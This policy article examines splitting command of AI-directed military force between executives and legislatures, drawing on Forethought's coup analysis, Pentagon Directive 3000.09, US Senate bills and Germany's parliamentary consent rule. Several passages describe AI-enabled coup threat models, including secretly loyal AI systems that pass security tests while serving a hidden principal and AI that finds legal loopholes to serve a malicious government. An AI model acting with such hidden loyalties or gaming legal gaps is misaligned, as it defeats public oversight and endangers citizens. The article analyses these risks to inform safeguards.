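# Splitting command of autonomous forces across branches of government

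## What splitting command of autonomous forces means

Splitting command of autonomous forces means that an executive, usually a president or prime minister, may use AI-directed military or police force only if a second institution, such as a legislature, court or independent commission, agrees. Some states already apply a version of this to ordinary troops. Germany's parliament votes on armed deployments abroad, and the US War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits how long a president may keep forces in hostilities without congressional authorization. Rules specific to AI-directed force are newer and mostly still proposals.

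The first argument for such rules is that a ruler who wants to turn an army on the public, or stay in office after losing an election, needs many soldiers, police officers and officials to go along. Any of them can refuse, leak, stall or do the job badly. The soldiers whom South Korea's president sent into parliament in December 2024 held back from dragging out the lawmakers, who then voted to end martial law. No constitution lists this kind of reluctance as a check on power, and it is unreliable because soldiers often do obey. But an AI system built to obey would not be reluctant, so a government could lose the check by buying equipment, without changing any law.

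### The argument from obedient machines

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar at the research nonprofit Forethought, starts from the point that even dictators depend on other people. Force needs personnel, government needs civil servants and the economy needs workers, and this dependence spreads power. The report argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace those people with systems that answer to one person, who could then seize a state without persuading anyone. Military competition would push states to deploy such systems, and a war scare would push them to do so quickly. A coup would not require full automation, since a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening.

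Davidson and his co-authors name three risk factors. The most obvious is open loyalty to an institution's leader, as when a head of state cites his position as commander-in-chief to insist that military robots obey his orders. The second is secret loyalty, where someone at an AI company builds systems that pass every security test but later act for a hidden principal. The third is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan, or hack into existing forces.

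Splitting command mainly guards against forces that are openly loyal to one leader. If the law requires a parliamentary vote before the robots can move, a president's order is no longer enough, at least on paper. Split command does little against secretly loyal or hacked machines, because whoever controls them never asks for approval. Audits and computer security have to address those threats. The Forethought report recommends that governments let no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and requiring a second institution's consent is one way to do that.

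The strongest doubt about the argument is that AI systems are not inherently loyal to their commanders. Davidson and his co-authors concede this, and they expect close scrutiny of military systems to create pressure to make them follow the law. If engineers can build robots that reliably refuse unlawful orders, those robots would be a better safeguard than frightened conscripts, and automation might strengthen the check that soldiers provide by refusing such orders.

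Forethought's report argues that several ordinary pressures work against building autonomous forces that refuse illegal orders. Commanders have a legitimate claim to be obeyed. Nobody has a good specification of what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what the law is. And military users may be reluctant to let software overrule an officer who insists that an order is legal. In one of the report's scenarios, engineers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. This seems the most likely way for things to go wrong, because it doesn't require the designers to have bad intentions.

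The timing of the risk is also in doubt, because all three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, including machines that can fully replace human soldiers. Drones still need people to arm, launch and repair them, and those people can refuse. But governments are already preparing. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the US Defense Department plans to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters, with initial operations by 1 October 2027. This does not show that a coup using robots is likely, but it makes it reasonable to ask, while the forces are still being designed, what should replace soldiers' ability to refuse orders.

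### What the Pentagon's own rule requires

Any rule about autonomous forces has to say which weapons it covers. American debates use the definitions in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

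A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person picks its targets and autonomous if it picks them itself. A semi-autonomous missile may find its own way, decide when to fire and home in on its target, so long as a person chose that target. The choice also has to be fairly specific. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a target group, but a model of tank does not. So a drone that goes into a valley to destroy any tank of a certain type is autonomous, even if a general drew the boundaries of the valley. It is still autonomous if an operator watches and can stop it, though the directive calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

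Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive's 2023 text dropped the word "human" that had preceded "operator" in the 2012 version. The change is smaller than it sounds because the glossary defines an operator as a person. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines and all unarmed platforms, so a law that copied its scope would not cover a fleet of surveillance drones.

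Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Some concrete duties come with that phrase:

- Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for further input.
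- Operators must have training, a readable interface and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding.

Some weapons do not need the senior review, including supervised systems that shoot at objects such as incoming missiles to defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

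The directive doesn't settle how much judgment is appropriate or when a person must exercise it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, noted that the standard has lacked a clear definition. As Horowitz (2025) explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, American policy does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each engagement. Many people, including Pentagon officials, believe it does. The judgment can come when a commander decides to launch, well before the weapon has selected a target. There is a decent reason for this looseness, since a ship under missile attack may not have time for anyone to approve each shot. But it also means the standard does little to limit a commander who wants to use a lot of autonomous force.

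The executive can also change the rule by itself. A single official, the deputy secretary of defense, approved the 2023 version, which cancelled the 2012 one. The Pentagon decided to revise the older text when its ten-year term ended, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update the directive, with a review every year. The new version is to ensure that the military adopts AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline passed on 3 September, and no replacement appears to have come out by early December.

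The memorandum calls for AI that follows the law and respects the chain of command, which is close to the pairing in the Forethought scenario. It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". It does not specify who decides what is lawful if the president and a court disagree.

Congress has mostly watched. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter what would protect servicemembers and allies if a hurried rewrite weakened testing or curtailed human judgment. His letter cannot delay the rewrite, but the 2026 bills would go further, and one Senate draft would write the existing review process into law.

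### A human in the loop belongs to the same chain of command

A rule requiring a human in the loop does not split command, because the operator who approves a strike works for the commander who wants it. The officials who review new weapons under Directive 3000.09 also work under the president. They are under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the working group that advises them consists entirely of federal employees and active-duty service members. A president who dislikes their answers can look for replacements. These people are good at catching errors, such as a weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank, but they are much less able to stop a president from deliberately misusing the weapons.

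Here, a second institution means one that does not answer to the commander. Its members are elected or hold appointments that the commander cannot easily end, so they can refuse the commander without losing their jobs. Courts and commissions vary a good deal in how well they fit this description.

The two kinds of check also tend to apply to different decisions. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish AI used in fighting a war, such as to choose targets, from AI that shapes a state's decision to go to war. An operator typically deals with targeting, while legislatures have usually claimed a say in whether to go to war. Automated self-defense blurs the distinction, because a machine that answers an attack on its own, or two sides' drones that react to each other, could begin a war that nobody decided on. A parliament cannot vote in the seconds such an exchange takes,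 so it could only decide beforehand whether and where to permit such machines.

Private companies have been another source of refusal from outside the chain of command. In February and March 2026, Liang reported, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system the military depends on. There is a fair argument that an army should not lose the use of its equipment in the middle of a war because a vendor objects. But the directive also removes one of the few ways for someone who does not work for the president to refuse, and it gives no public body that power instead.

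Enforcement is a harder problem. When a legislature votes against a war today, the vote has effect partly because officers, pilots and military lawyers treat it as binding. Without those people, a president with obedient machines could ignore the vote. Split command would then depend on human refusal, the check whose loss it was meant to make up for. Forethought acknowledges a version of this problem in its report, a "real risk" that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It also argues that there are some safeguards, including technically enforced ones, that nobody can remove alone. Approval might work that way too, if the weapons needed a code that the second institution held, or if engineers trained them not to deploy without a recorded vote. A machine could at least check whether parliament has voted more easily than whether an order is lawful, though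 someone could forge the record.

### Approval before, during or after

A second institution can share command in three ways. Under prior authorization, the law forbids the use of force until the institution approves it. With termination power, the executive can use force until the institution orders it to stop. With review afterwards, the institution examines what the executive did and can publish findings, punish people or change the rules for next time. These arrangements differ most clearly in what happens if the institution does nothing.

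Suppose a president orders 300 armed drones to patrol a strait for 90 days, with permission to select and engage any fast boat that closes on a tanker. The legislature is evenly split, its leaders would rather avoid the subject, and it never votes.

Under prior authorization, the drones stay on the ground until the president wins a majority in the legislature. This is the strongest of the three arrangements, but it also has the most obvious drawback, because the drones cannot respond if boats attack a tanker on the second day. Most designs would therefore allow an exception for emergencies, which gives much of the power to whoever decides what counts as an emergency.

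If the legislature instead has the power to terminate the operation, the drones launch on the first day and keep flying. Opponents, rather than supporters, then need a majority, and they have to assemble it during a live operation, using information largely from the commander they want to stop. If the president extends the patrol on day 90, the extension also stands unless the legislature votes to end it.

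When review comes afterwards, the drones also fly, and if nobody acts, nobody reads the logs. Even a diligent inquiry on day 120 cannot bring back a fishing crew that the drones mistook for attackers. Review still has some value, because a president who expects an inquiry may behave more carefully. Congress has used this form of review for autonomous weapons so far. Under a section of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, the defense secretary must tell Congress about waivers of the directive but does not need its agreement. In another case of review afterwards, a congressional watchdog found that the department's AI projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines, as Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

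A rule can also change its default partway through. For example, the president might be able to deploy drones alone for 30 days, after which the drones must return unless the legislature has voted to keep them deployed.

Congressional inaction may not fully block the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, even though a new unified combatant command needs a statute. In the memo that Vincent obtained, the two signatories wrote that if legislation is not forthcoming, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." How much of the command he could assemble that way depends on which powers he already holds.

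## Choosing what needs approval: a system, a mission or a single strike

A rule requiring a second institution's consent must specify what that institution consents to. Congress could vote on an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon buys it, before military units receive it, or before a president sends it to a particular war. In theory, an outside body could also approve each strike. An institution that decides later knows more about what the weapon will do but has less time to decide.

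If Congress votes on a weapon before buying it, members have months to study it, and committees already review major purchases in some detail. But nobody can know then where the weapon will end up. Drones that Congress bought to sink missile boats in the Pacific could later patrol an American city. A software update could also turn a weapon that needs an operator to pick its targets into one that picks its own.

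Fielding, when operational units receive the weapon, comes later, after most of the testing, so it is a better time to ask whether the weapon works and who can switch it off. When a president wants to send it to a theatre, meaning a particular region or war, legislators also know the enemy, the area and roughly how long the mission should last. A country starts few such missions in a year, so a legislature could vote on every one. But legislators would often have to decide in the middle of a crisis, relying mostly on the executive's account of it.

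### The arithmetic of the Iran campaign

Approval of each strike would come closest to the act that kills people, but there can be too many strikes to review. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the US military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. At ten minutes per target, a single court or commission would need 167 hours, or about a week without a break, to review them all.

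The pace fell later, but not enough to change the answer. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn declaration that the military had fired on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and the watchdog group Airwars counted 17,000 US and Israeli targets over 40 days.

| Period | Average gap between targets | Ten-minute reviews, total | Panels working around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 167 hours | 7 |
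| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 173 seconds | 333 hours | 4 |
| 17,000 targets in 40 days | 203 seconds | 2,833 hours | 3 |

Seven outside panels could have reviewed every strike on the first day at ten minutes per target, but that is enough time to read a file and not to question it. At an hour per target, the review would have needed 42 panels. A staff of that size, cleared for secret intelligence and working beside the commanders day and night, would start to look like another targeting staff. Some targets, such as a truck carrying a missile, would also drive away before a panel finished reading.

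AI is much of the reason for these numbers. Just Security puts the first day's total at ten times what the military could process before it had the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. At 100 targets a day, reviewing each one for ten minutes would take under 17 hours in total, which one body working in shifts could manage.

The strike that hit an elementary school in Minab during the campaign is the best argument for reviewing strikes individually. Reporting cited by Just Security indicates that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, although the Pentagon had not published its findings. An outside reviewer who saw those warnings might well have refused to approve the strike. But the military already had the warnings, and a reviewer would have seen them only if the same commanders had put them in the file.

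An outside institution can therefore approve the fielding of a system and its deployment to a theatre. It can also approve purchases, though a purchase vote does little to determine how a system is used. It can approve single strikes only where they are rare, as a nuclear launch would be. Fielding and deployment probably both need a vote, because a legislature that approves only missions may send out a robot it has never examined, and if it approves only weapons, it has no say over whom the president uses them against.

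### Limits that software applies to every strike

An institution that cannot review each strike can still limit strikes in advance. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists some ways to make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opponents: requiring more than one person or body to consent before the weapon works (multi-party authorization), capping how much autonomous force any one human can command, and using software to disable the weapon outside a set area (geofencing).

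Forethought offers these as ideas for others to develop and gives no numbers. But they avoid the need to approve each strike separately. If a legislature votes once for a geofence around a strait, the limit applies to every strike without delaying the commander. A cap also lets a rule depend on scale rather than the type of weapon. An officer with 20 drones might need no permission, while a president who wants 2,000 under one command would need a second institution to agree.

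Both limits have obvious workarounds. If Pentagon staff can edit the geofence, the Pentagon can change it whenever it chooses. A president could get past a cap on each commander by spreading the drones among 50 loyal officers. To prevent that, the cap would have to cover the combined drones of everyone who takes orders from the same person, which in an army eventually means the whole force. Forethought's list also includes comprehensive logs of government AI use and automatic alerts to bodies such as congressional committees. Logs would at least make it harder to move a boundary quietly.

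### O'Keefe's proposal: a ban that Congress lifts case by case

Cullen O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, sets out the fullest plan for approving AI at the level of the system. O'Keefe models the plan, which covers government AI generally and not only weapons, on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate confirms only senior officials because it could never vet every clerk and soldier. But if a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who runs the department.

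Congress would begin by naming certain government functions as "Protected Use Cases" and banning AI in them by default. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, but does not give a full list. The nearest existing law is the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps the regular military out of domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it.

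Congress would then approve some things in advance. These might include narrow AI systems, which are unlikely to replace enough officials to weaken the human check on the president. They would also include development and testing, because an agency needs to be able to build a prototype before it can describe a system to Congress. O'Keefe wants generous funding for prototypes, partly so that companies will take part despite the risk that Congress rejects the system.

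For anything else, the executive would send Congress a report on the system it wants to use. The report would describe the underlying models and safeguards, the test results, who may operate the system and for what, and which later changes the agency could make without asking again. These might include repairs and security fixes, but not a new and riskier use. After negotiation, Congress would pass an ordinary law permitting that one deployment, possibly with an expiry date or a clause ending the permission if the agency breaks a condition. The ban would stay in place for every other system. Federal employees who willfully broke it would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who willfully helped them.

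O'Keefe would also give Congress its own experts, in a Congressional AI Research Office, so that Congress does not have to rely on the executive branch's tests of the executive's own systems. The office would resemble the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional agency that lost its funding, but would have separate majority and minority staffs alongside a shared nonpartisan one.

O'Keefe considers it reasonable to worry that Congress is too weak and gridlocked for this, but he argues that automating the executive branch without more aggressive oversight could hardly be "anything other than disastrous". Congress has also done such work before. Early Congresses fixed the number of troops and even their daily rations, and today's members are still closely involved in large defense purchases. He concedes that new staff alone are unlikely to make Congress more active.

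This reply is stronger on whether Congress should have the job than on whether it would do the job well. Under a default ban, a system stays prohibited if Congress does nothing. That seems tolerable for a system that searches Americans' records for crimes, since the country managed without one before. It is harder to accept for a weapon that troops need against a new kind of attack. O'Keefe's suggested list is almost entirely domestic, so his reply suits his own proposal better than a ban on weapons for use abroad.

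### Why AI that follows the law is not enough for O'Keefe

O'Keefe has argued for "law-following" government AI, which would refuse illegal orders, and still thinks that firm legal rules are crucial. But he does not think such AI would make approval by Congress unnecessary, because the law will always have gaps, and clever AI systems will be good at finding ones they can use without breaking the law.

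In his example, a system that hunts for crimes would combine records that agencies already hold lawfully, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. Each step could be legal, so a machine that checked every action against the law might not block any of them. A malicious government could still aim the system at its opponents and ignore its friends, and defendants rarely succeed in arguing that prosecutors singled them out.

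O'Keefe adds that good behavior in gray areas depends on something like character, which no statute can define in advance. Members of Congress can still judge that quality in a particular system, much as senators judge a nominee's record at a hearing. The comparison is a little generous, because a new model has only test results to examine instead of a career.

Still, law-following AI has an advantage over a vote, because it could check every action at machine speed, including a thousand strikes that no committee could review. The two safeguards work at different points, so a government could sensibly want both.

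### Gillibrand's bill, S.4656

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June as S.4656, would apply a ban of this kind to weapons. The Defense Department could not "develop, procure, field, or employ" an autonomous weapon system, a term that the bill defines much as Directive 3000.09 does. Some systems are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they choose their own targets.
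- Weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, when they defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attack. They may fire only at objects such as missiles, drones and military vessels, never at individuals.
- Interception of surface-to-air missiles.
- Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons, such as jammers, used against equipment.

The defense secretary would have to certify each exempt system to the congressional defense committees 30 days before fielding it. The certificate would cover legal review, realistic testing and limits on time and place. Congress would be notified but would not vote. The requirement would create a lot of paperwork, since almost every guided missile is semi-autonomous.

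A weapon outside the exemptions may be fielded only if Congress enacts a joint resolution "specifically naming the system and the authorized mission set". Congress must use a joint resolution, which goes to the president, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot bind the executive without that step. To seek approval, the secretary may send the two armed services committees a request with a classified annex. The annex must explain why semi-autonomous weapons cannot do the job, what limits will apply, how the department will prevent unintended escalation, and what human judgment remains. It must also include a legal opinion from the department's general counsel.

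A member must introduce the resolution within 30 days of the request. If the committee has not reported it 20 calendar days later, it goes to the floor calendar. Any senator can then move to take it up, and that motion cannot be debated or filibustered. Debate on the resolution is limited to ten hours, split evenly between the two sides, and nobody can offer amendments. A final vote follows immediately. An approval expires after three years, and to renew it the secretary must certify that the system stayed within its limits.

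The 300 drones that were to patrol a strait and attack fast boats closing on a tanker would need approval from Congress if nobody supervised them. If operators watched them and could call off an attack, the secretary could try to classify them as local defense of a crewed ship, which needs no vote. Much would therefore depend on how the Pentagon describes a mission, and the official who wants the weapon also signs the certificate.

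The strikes on Iran would not have needed a vote if people selected the targets the software proposed. Gillibrand's bill classes AI support for lethal targeting as a "high-consequence" application, which an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve. Congress gets 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each category, or notice within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, asked in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* what such a law would achieve if a Pentagon official could sign off on such uses.

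The approval procedure also has drafting problems. The bill requires a resolution that names the system and its missions, but the wording it prescribes leaves only the date to be filled in. Members would approve "the autonomous weapon system described in the request", with the details in a classified annex that they could not amend. The ban also covers development, and unlike O'Keefe's plan, the bill makes no general allowance for prototypes. The annex does not have to include test results, although separate provisions require testing before the weapon goes into operation.

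The House of Representatives has no timetable for a floor vote. The 20-day rule gets a resolution out of committee there, but the special motion and the limit on debate exist only in the Senate. House leaders could block a weapon that most members wanted by never scheduling a vote. Expedited procedures, which force a vote by a deadline and prevent leaders or a filibuster from blocking it, would need to cover both chambers.

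The bill also applies only to the Defense Department. Police forces, immigration agents and the Department of Homeland Security could buy the same machines without approval. The military could use an approved weapon in a new war without another vote if its mission was already authorized, so the bill controls systems more than deployments. It has no emergency exception for banned weapons and sets no penalties for violations. Presidents would probably also object that it intrudes on their power as commander-in-chief.

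### Bills that leave the decision with the Pentagon

Gillibrand's bill was one of several that followed the fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Liang reported that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. On 26 March, federal judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. The announcement of one Senate bill, Office of Senator Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), linked the bill directly to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist AI companies.

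Few of the bills split command, perhaps because the dispute that prompted them was about which uses of AI should be off limits. Senators mostly listed forbidden uses and set duties for the Pentagon. Of the Senate bills that Just Security compared, only Gillibrand's seems to require Congress to approve a weapon by vote.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, introduced on 17 March, offers the clearest contrast. It forbids lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", but the defense secretary may waive the ban on a particular system for up to a year and renew the waiver. The secretary must certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and that the system errs no more often than trained human operators doing the same job. Congress learns of the waiver up to five days after the secretary issues it. The error test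 is a serious one if error rates can be measured, but an accurate system can still be used for a bad purpose.

Critics and supporters of these bills disagreed about how much the exceptions matter. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Responsible Statecraft that both senators' exceptions were very strict, though he conceded that a determined Pentagon will always find a way around Congress. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict noted that waivers are common in national security bills, but thought an affirmative vote by Congress was preferable when a system could kill civilians with little human intervention. Chappell's position is stronger on the question of who commands, because even a strict waiver leaves the decision to the person the rule is supposed to restrain.

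The RAIDA Act, a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, falls in between. It would let the secretary exempt a weapon from its review rules after finding the weapon safer than the alternatives. PolicyRisk's *S4707* (2026), a summary of the bill, describes a 30-day period in which the defense committees could object. If they did not, the exemption would take effect. Even an objection might not bind the secretary, given the 1983 ruling.

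Most of the Coons–Reed text went into the Senate's draft of the annual defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. According to Just Security, that draft requires commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", which means being able to supervise, intervene and stop a weapon. It also sorts systems into two risk tiers and creates a record of failures and accidents. The draft includes Slotkin's prohibitions but not her bill's waiver, so it is stricter on paper. But the Pentagon would still decide what "appropriate" human judgment means. The office responsible for operational testing would gain new duties in a year when the administration asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, as Liang noted.

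The House version is less detailed. It tells the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and cover matters such as testing, auditing and human intervention, but leaves the content largely to the department.

| Text | Who can permit a restricted weapon or use | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand, S.4656 | Congress, by joint resolution | The ban stays |
| Slotkin, S.4113 | The defense secretary, by waiver | The waiver stands |
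| Coons–Reed, S.4707 | The defense secretary, subject to committee objection | The exemption stands |
| Senate defense bill | Pentagon reviewers, within fixed prohibitions | Approved weapons go ahead |
| House defense bill | The Pentagon, under a directive it updates itself | Approved weapons go ahead |

A separate House bill from July would regulate individual strikes. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require human oversight or approval of intentionally lethal force and, for five years, a check of every AI-generated target against a source that does not use AI. Missile defense is exempt. The checkers would work for the commander, so the bill does not split command, but it could slow a war down considerably, which may be what its supporters want. If checking a target without AI takes about as much work as finding one did before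 Maven, the same staff could clear about 100 targets a day instead of 1,000.

### What happened to the defense bill

Lawmakers put the AI rules in the defense authorization act because Congress passes one nearly every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 in June, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The draft would also write the planned headquarters for autonomous forces into law. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in mid-July to protest the war in Iran, even though Democratic senators had written most of its AI limits, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that also attached a disputed voter-identification measure. Senate Republican leaders said they lacked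 the votes for that measure.

The bill was still unfinished in the autumn. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged members to add AI safeguards, and in November Senate appropriators were still citing the committee's draft. No final act appears to have passed by early December. Just Security had expected the two chambers to agree on a compromise in December or January, the usual time.

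The delay counts against O'Keefe's hopes for Congress, but less than it might seem. Members of both parties on the Senate committee accepted limits on military AI, and a dispute over Iran and voter identification held up the bill. Annual must-pass bills attract such disputes. A request under S.4656 would be considered on its own, with no amendments allowed, so it would probably fare better in the Senate. In the House, it would still have to wait for the leadership to schedule a vote.

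## Requiring a parliament's consent before forces deploy

Gillibrand's bill would have Congress approve weapons, whereas Germany has its parliament approve missions. Since 1994, the German government has needed a vote of approval from the Bundestag, the elected lower house, before sending armed troops abroad. The German rule is one of the best-documented trials of prior authorization in any democracy.

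Germany's Federal Constitutional Court derived the requirement for parliamentary consent from the constitution, the Basic Law, although no article states it. The case concerned missions in Bosnia and Somalia that the government had approved on its own in 1993. *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr* (1994) allowed the armed forces, the Bundeswehr, to join such missions, but required the government to get the Bundestag's approval first, except in emergencies.

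The consent rule addresses a concern similar to the worry about obedient machines. The Federal Constitutional Court (2015) later explained that the constitution's provisions on the military are meant to keep the armed forces from becoming an instrument of power that only the government controls. A commission at IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, pointed out in *Für eine Stärkung des Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetzes* that a 2009 judgment counted the rule as part of the untouchable core of the constitution. A new majority therefore could not repeal the rule by passing a law, as it could repeal S.4656.

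The Bundestag has only a veto. It cannot order a deployment, and once it has agreed to one, the government runs the operation.

### What the government has to ask for

The 1994 judgment left the procedure to the legislature, which set it out eleven years later in the Parliamentary Participation Act (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2005). The act requires the government to send its request in good time before the deployment. The request must state the task, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, the capabilities of the force, the planned duration, and the expected cost and funding.

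The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it. When the chamber debated the bill, Petra Pau, then a member for the small left-wing party PDS, said this restriction amounted to parliament declaring itself incompetent, since members could only say yes or no to what a government had already decided (Pau, 2004). She had a point, because the government writes the limits meant to restrain it. But a chamber of several hundred people would be a poor place to draft a military operation, and members who dislike a limit can still refuse the whole request. S.4656 has the same restriction.

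The Bundestag can approve minor missions without a vote. If the government explains why a deployment is of low intensity and importance, the president of the Bundestag circulates the request, and it passes automatically after seven days unless one parliamentary group or five percent of members demand a vote. Such missions include reconnaissance parties armed only for self-defense and individual soldiers on exchange with allied forces. A commission that reviewed the Act for the Bundestag in 2015 devoted a section of its report to the procedure's lack of use.

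The Act lets the government deploy forces before the Bundestag consents if danger is imminent. The government must inform the Bundestag before and during the operation, request consent without delay, and end the operation if the Bundestag refuses. The same rules apply to rescues in which a public debate would endanger the people awaiting rescue. The Bundestag can also revoke consent it has already given.

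When the government asks to extend a mission, the old mandate continues until two sitting days after members receive the request, so troops do not have to leave because parliament is not sitting.

The Bundestag must approve a deployment even under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, the mutual defense clause, according to *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025), a note by its research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. A refusal would probably breach Germany's treaty obligations, so the Bundestag's freedom to refuse is mostly theoretical in that case. If Germany itself comes under attack, a parliamentary declaration of a "state of defense" authorizes the use of force at home and abroad without a separate vote.

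### One mandate from cabinet to vote

After the terrorist attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015, France asked its European partners for help against the Islamic State. On 1 December the German cabinet decided to send up to 1,200 soldiers, with reconnaissance jets, a tanker aircraft and a frigate to escort a French aircraft carrier. Three days later the Bundestag approved the deployment by 445 votes to 145, with seven abstentions (Federal Constitutional Court, 2019), and the operation began on 6 December.

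Those three days suggest that a parliament can decide quickly enough for modern war, at least when its government chooses to join one. They also left little time for scrutiny. The governing coalition held about four-fifths of the seats, so the outcome can't have been in much doubt.

The mandate had an end date, so the mission would have ended unless the government asked for an extension and the Bundestag granted it. The government asked on 13 October 2016, and on 10 November the Bundestag voted by roll call to extend the mandate until the end of 2017, according to a briefing by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2017).

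The Left Party's parliamentary group, which had voted against the mission, asked the Constitutional Court to declare that the mission violated the Bundestag's rights. The judges dismissed the application as inadmissible because the Bundestag had consented and the court does not use this kind of proceeding to examine whether a war is lawful in general.

### Surveillance flights over Turkey

The harder disputes have been about missions that the government never brought to a vote. In February 2003, with an American invasion of Iraq approaching, NATO sent AWACS radar planes to watch Turkish airspace. The planes carried no weapons, but they could guide fighter aircraft to a target. German soldiers made up about a third of the crews and took part in all 105 flights.

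Chancellor Gerhard Schröder told the Bundestag that the flights were routine and needed no vote. The FDP, a liberal opposition party, moved that the government ask for one. The Bundestag rejected the motion by 303 votes to 274. The majority presumably declined to defend parliament's right of consent because it supported the chancellor.

The FDP's parliamentary group went to court two days later. German law allows a single group to sue on behalf of the whole Bundestag, which is an advantage over the American system, where courts have mostly refused to hear lawmakers' complaints about war. The judges denied a temporary order within days. The Federal Constitutional Court (2008) eventually ruled that the government had violated the Bundestag's right to consent, but the flights had ended five years earlier.

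The test in that judgment is whether there is a concrete expectation that German soldiers will become involved in armed conflict. This requires more than a theoretical possibility, but no shooting has to take place. Unarmed soldiers can be involved if they supply information important for using weapons or if their reconnaissance directly steers the operation. The judges decide whether the test is met without deferring to the government's forecast, and they resolve doubtful cases in parliament's favor.

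A German general also testified that withdrawing his soldiers from the AWACS crews had been practically impossible, because NATO would have had to stop the whole operation. The court took this as a reason for parliament to vote before deployment. The testimony also suggests a limit on termination powers, since a parliament with the legal right to recall a force may be unable to do so in practice if its allies depend on that force.

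### A rescue that ended before anyone could vote

In February 2011, during the uprising in Libya, the German government decided to fly the staff of German companies out of Nafurah. The foreign minister phoned the leaders of the parliamentary groups the evening before the flight. On 26 February two transport planes with armed soldiers on board collected 132 people, 22 of them German, and took them to Crete without incident. The Greens demanded a vote after the fact. The minister replied that the flight was humanitarian and needed no approval.

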